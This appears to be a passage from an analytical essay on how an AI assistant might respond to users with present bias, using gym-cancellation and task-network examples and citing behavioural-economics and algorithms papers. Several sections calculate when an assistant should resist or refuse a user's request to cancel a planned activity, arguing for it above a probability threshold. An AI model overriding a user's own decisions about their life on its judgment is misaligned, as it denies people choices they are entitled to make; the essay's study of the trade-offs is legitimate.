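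Anthropic trains its Claude models using an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It asks Claude to consider how a user's life goes in the long run as well as what the user wants right now, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should try to fix it that way. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

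Their test for dependence is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills. This test gives the homework student's earlier statement some weight against a later request for the finished answer, without requiring an estimate of β. Askell and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give users, and they leave much of that decision to the model's judgment.

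Under both policies, strong statistical evidence that a user is present-biased can justify a question or a reminder. It seems much less likely to justify refusing to cancel the class, unless the user had earlier asked the assistant to refuse.

### When holding to the plan pays

Suppose a user booked Tuesday's class on Sunday and asks the assistant on Tuesday afternoon to cancel it. Let p be the probability that the change of plan comes from present bias and not from new information, such as a sore throat. If the assistant yields to present bias, the user loses Y. If it resists when the user has a good reason, the user loses R. Holding to the plan pays only if

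$$pY > (1-p)R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{R}{R+Y}$$

If Y = 1 and R = 3, p must exceed 0.75. R will often be larger than Y, because when the assistant wrongly overrules a user, the user has to attend a class with a sore throat and may also stop trusting the assistant.

An estimate of β helps to determine p, but only together with an assumption about how often good reasons arise. Suppose that a visit brings a benefit of 8, that its effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that the user learns the effort only on the day. Planning to go is sensible, since the expected effort is 5. On a fifth of days the effort turns out to be above 8, and canceling is right by the long-run criterion. The user cancels whenever the effort is above 8β, so if β is at most 1,

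$$p = \frac{0.8(1-\beta)}{1-0.8\beta}$$

The loss from yielding also depends on β and averages 4(1 − β). A user with a β just below 1 skips only visits that were barely worth the effort, while a strongly biased user also skips easy and valuable ones. The loss from wrongly resisting is fixed at 3 in the table, with 1 for the average excess of effort over benefit and 2 for annoyance and lost trust.

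| β | p | Average loss from yielding | p needed to justify resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (effort experiment in Berkeley) | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 (the running example) | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 (gym members) | 0.64 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.28 (workers whose choice was certain to count) | 0.74 | 2.88 | 0.51 |

If the loss from yielding were always 1, none of these estimates would raise p to 0.75. With the losses in the table, the assistant should resist only if β is below about 0.57. The estimate for gym members is just below that threshold. When Strack and Taubinsky allow for surprises, the Berkeley data are consistent with any β from 0.66 to 1.12, and the assistant should not resist at any of those values.

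An assistant that is unsure of β should average the saving from resisting over the possible values of β, rather than calculate it from the average β. For each planned visit, resisting saves the user 3.2(1 − β)² units on average but loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.28 or 0.89. The average, 0.585, is above the cut-off, so an assistant that used it would let the user cancel. But resisting is better, because the expected saving is about 0.85 units, most of it from the case where the user is strongly biased. A very low β therefore affects the decision more than its probability alone suggests.

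The weakest part of this calculation is the distribution of effort. In this example, a user with β = 0.7 cancels on 44 percent of days, but so does a user with no present bias whose effort is above 8 on 44 percent of days. The value of p is 0.55 for the first user and zero for the second. The assistant cannot distinguish them by their cancellation rate, however long it observes them, so it cannot compute p without other evidence.

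An assistant needs less certainty to take a gentler action. Suppose that asking about the cancellation causes 0.1 units of irritation, whether or not the user has a good reason, and persuades a third of users who are giving in to go after all, which makes each of them 1 unit better off. The question is then worth asking if p/3 is more than 0.1, which means the probability p that the user is giving in only has to exceed 0.3.

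### Gentler options and what they reveal

An assistant can begin by asking the user in advance. On Sunday, it can ask whether to book an upcoming class and under what circumstances the user would want to cancel. Ericson and Laibson define time consistency over contingent plans, and a list of exceptions is about as close as an assistant can get to observing one. If the user names illness and working past seven, cancelling for either reason follows the plan, while cancelling for any other reason may reflect present bias. The dated answers also record the user's advance choices, which a log of behavior lacks.

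Naivete does not change which gym visits a person asks for in advance, so it does not make that answer a worse guide to their goals. But naive users do not expect an ordinary lack of enthusiasm, so they see no reason to tell the assistant how to respond to it. The assistant could ask what it should do if they want to cancel and none of the reasons they gave for cancelling applies. It should not ask straight after a workout, when people plan too little.

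When a user asks to cancel, the assistant can ask what changed. For the user whose β is 0.7, the odds are 1.2 to 1 that a cancellation comes from present bias. Suppose that 80 percent of people with a good reason name something specific, and that 30 percent of people giving in to present bias do too. If the user names nothing specific, the odds rise to 1.2 × 0.7/0.2 = 4.2, and p is 0.81. If they name something specific, the odds fall to 1.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.45, and p is 0.31. The answer can move p across the threshold, which better estimates of β might not do.

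Asking works only as long as the two groups answer differently. If users learn that the assistant argues when an answer is vague, those who are giving in will also name something specific, and the answers will no longer distinguish the two groups. An assistant that accepts every answer without arguing will probably get honest answers more often.

A naive user may sincerely mislead the assistant, because each lapse feels like an exception. Several weeks of answers are more revealing than any single one. If a user expected to be "unusually tired" on one Tuesday in ten but reports it on six in ten, the assistant can show them the forecasting error. They may have underestimated their tiredness rather than their present bias, but a more realistic plan would help in either case. The assistant should point out the error explicitly, since showing gym members a graph of their past visits did not by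 itself improve their forecasts.

**Reminders** help users who forget, and randomizing their timing shows how much forgetting contributes to lapses. A reminder might have been enough for the Python students who forgot their own rules for using AI, but it would have helped those who dropped the rules under pressure less. A naive user reminded at noon can resolve to act in the evening, then wait for the next reminder. The assistant should therefore send a reminder when the user can act at once, and should not count a cheerful reply as success.

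Another option is to **set a default that is easy to undo**. The assistant books the class every week unless the user objects, and the user can cancel with one tap. Comparing cancellations made the evening before with those made on the day gives a rough version of a revision experiment and requires almost no effort from the user. A lack of cancellations is harder to interpret, because the user may just keep putting off changing the default.

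For example, an assistant enrolls a user in a meal plan that they dislike by 0.1 units a day, and leaving it takes 1 unit of effort. A person without present bias leaves today, because waiting until tomorrow would raise the total burden to 1.1 units. A naive person with β = 0.7 gives tomorrow's burden only 70% of its weight, so leaving tomorrow feels like 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 units, compared with 1 unit for leaving now. Each day they postpone leaving, expecting to do it the next day, and after a month they have lost 3 units to avoid 1 unit of effort. If leaving took only 0.2 units, waiting would feel like 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and they would leave at once. The cut-off in this example is about 0.23 units, so the assistant has to judge whether a default is easy to undo by comparing the effort of leaving with the daily harm of staying. Otherwise it will mistake procrastination for approval.

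The last option is to offer **commitments that users set themselves**. A mild version requires a day's notice for changes, as the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did. Users then choose every change in advance, so they can revise the plan but not on impulse. The exceptions they listed on Sunday would still apply immediately, because they can't always give a day's notice of problems such as illness.

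The assistant would learn more from prices than from acceptance. On Sunday, it could ask how much the user would pay to guarantee an ordinary Tuesday visit, and how much they would need to receive to go on a day when one of their exceptions applied, with both sums due on the same later date. If the answers are $2 and $6, these are the two losses in the decision rule, and the threshold is again 6/8 = 0.75. Repeating the first question on Tuesday would show how far the value of an ordinary visit had fallen.

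Asking naive users what a commitment is worth to them would make them look as if they did not care about the gym, because they expect to go without one and would pay nothing for it. They can still say what a visit is worth to them. Partially naive users are at greater risk, because they may accept a penalty that is too small to work and then pay it. An assistant can limit the damage by starting with commitments that cost no money, capping any losses, and letting a commitment lapse unless the user renews it. The losses of gym members who chose commitment contracts are a good reason not to start with forfeits.

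### Algorithms for guiding present-biased planners

Some plans are too complicated for an assistant to handle one visit at a time. Computer scientists study these with a model that Kleinberg and Oren published in 2014. A project is a network of steps, each with a cost, leading from a start to a goal that carries a reward r. At each point the person compares the remaining routes by their perceived cost, which is the cost of the next step plus β times the cost of everything after it. If the lowest perceived cost exceeds βr, they give up. Otherwise they take the first step of the route with that cost, then compare again. This person is naive, because they expect to follow the rest of the route as planned.

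*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) adds a principal, such as a teacher or a platform, who wants the person to complete certain steps. The principal may remove steps from the network or add new ones from a given list, and looks for the fewest changes that achieve this. In the paper's example, an engineer with β = 0.5 is building an AI tool for a reward of 36, and the team lead wants the tool to go through a full evaluation.

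| Route | Cost of each step | Perceived cost at the start | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut without the evaluation | 10, 2, 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Simplified version with partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Thorough route with the evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 30 |

The engineer takes the shortcut. If the team lead blocks it, the engineer switches to the simplified version, whose perceived cost of 18 just equals the perceived reward. The thorough route has a perceived cost of 20, so the engineer never starts it. The team lead therefore also adds a link costing 1 from the first stage of the simplified version to the point where the evaluation begins. The engineer still starts the simplified version. After the first stage, finishing it has a perceived cost of 8 + 8/2 = 12, while crossing over and doing the evaluation has a perceived cost of 1 + 20/2 = 11, so the engineer crosses over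 and completes the evaluation.

This solution depends on knowing β precisely. The engineer starts only if 10 + 16β is at most 36β, so β must be at least 0.5. They cross over only if 1 + 20β is less than 8 + 8β, so β must be below about 0.58. At 0.6 they finish the simplified version and skip the evaluation. At 0.45 they give up at the start, although they would have finished the original shortcut if nobody had interfered. Few estimates in the literature are precise enough to place a person within an interval that narrow.

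It also depends on naivete. A sophisticated engineer would foresee crossing over, perceive the route's cost as 10 + 21/2 = 20.5, and refuse to start.

A simpler design would be more reliable. If the thorough route were the only one and the reward were 40, the engineer would complete it with any β of 0.5 or more. This design removes more choices and requires the team lead to offer 4 more units of reward, but it does not need a precise estimate of β. Belova and colleagues look for the fewest changes given an exact β, so their method would not favor this design for its reliability.

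In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), Albers and Kraft model a designer who uses penalty fees to guide a person, knowing only that the person's β lies in some set. They prove that not knowing β reduces efficiency by at most a factor of two if β is fixed. If β can vary over time, the bound is 1 plus the ratio of the largest possible β to the smallest, or about 2.5 for a β between 0.66 and 1. An assistant can therefore plan for a range of β with a bounded loss of efficiency, provided that it knows the cost of each step and the user responds to the fees as the model predicts.

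Finding the best set of changes can also be hard for a computer. Belova and colleagues describe an algorithm that in effect guesses how far each point in the edited network should be from the goal. It then keeps the steps needed to make those distances correct and deletes any that would create a cheaper route or tempt the person away. Its running time is

$$|L|^{O(\mathrm{tw})}\cdot m^{O(1)}$$

where m is the number of steps, |L| is the number of different total costs that routes to the goal can have, and tw is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network departs from a simple branching tree. A project whose routes have at most 20 steps, each taking a whole number of hours up to 10, has at most 201 different totals, so the algorithm is practical if the network is also nearly a tree.

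If the number of different costs is not limited, the problem is NP-hard even at a treewidth of 2, so no known method solves every case quickly. Belova and others had already proved that the problem is NP-hard even when no route has more than eight steps. These are worst-case results, and a calendar assistant choosing among a few dozen possible changes could try them all. For such an assistant, the missing information about β and the user's costs is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

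The example also shows why it matters whom the principal works for. By taking the shortcut, the engineer would have spent 22 units of effort for a reward of 36, a net gain of 14. After the team lead's changes, they spend 31 units for a net gain of 5 and do an evaluation they never planned to do. An employer may be entitled to insist on the evaluation. But the method exploits the engineer's present bias, and a shopping platform could use it to lead customers, one small step at a time, to a purchase they had not planned. An assistant that works for the user would have to count the user's long-run costs when choosing which steps to add or remove, and show the user the whole route before they start.
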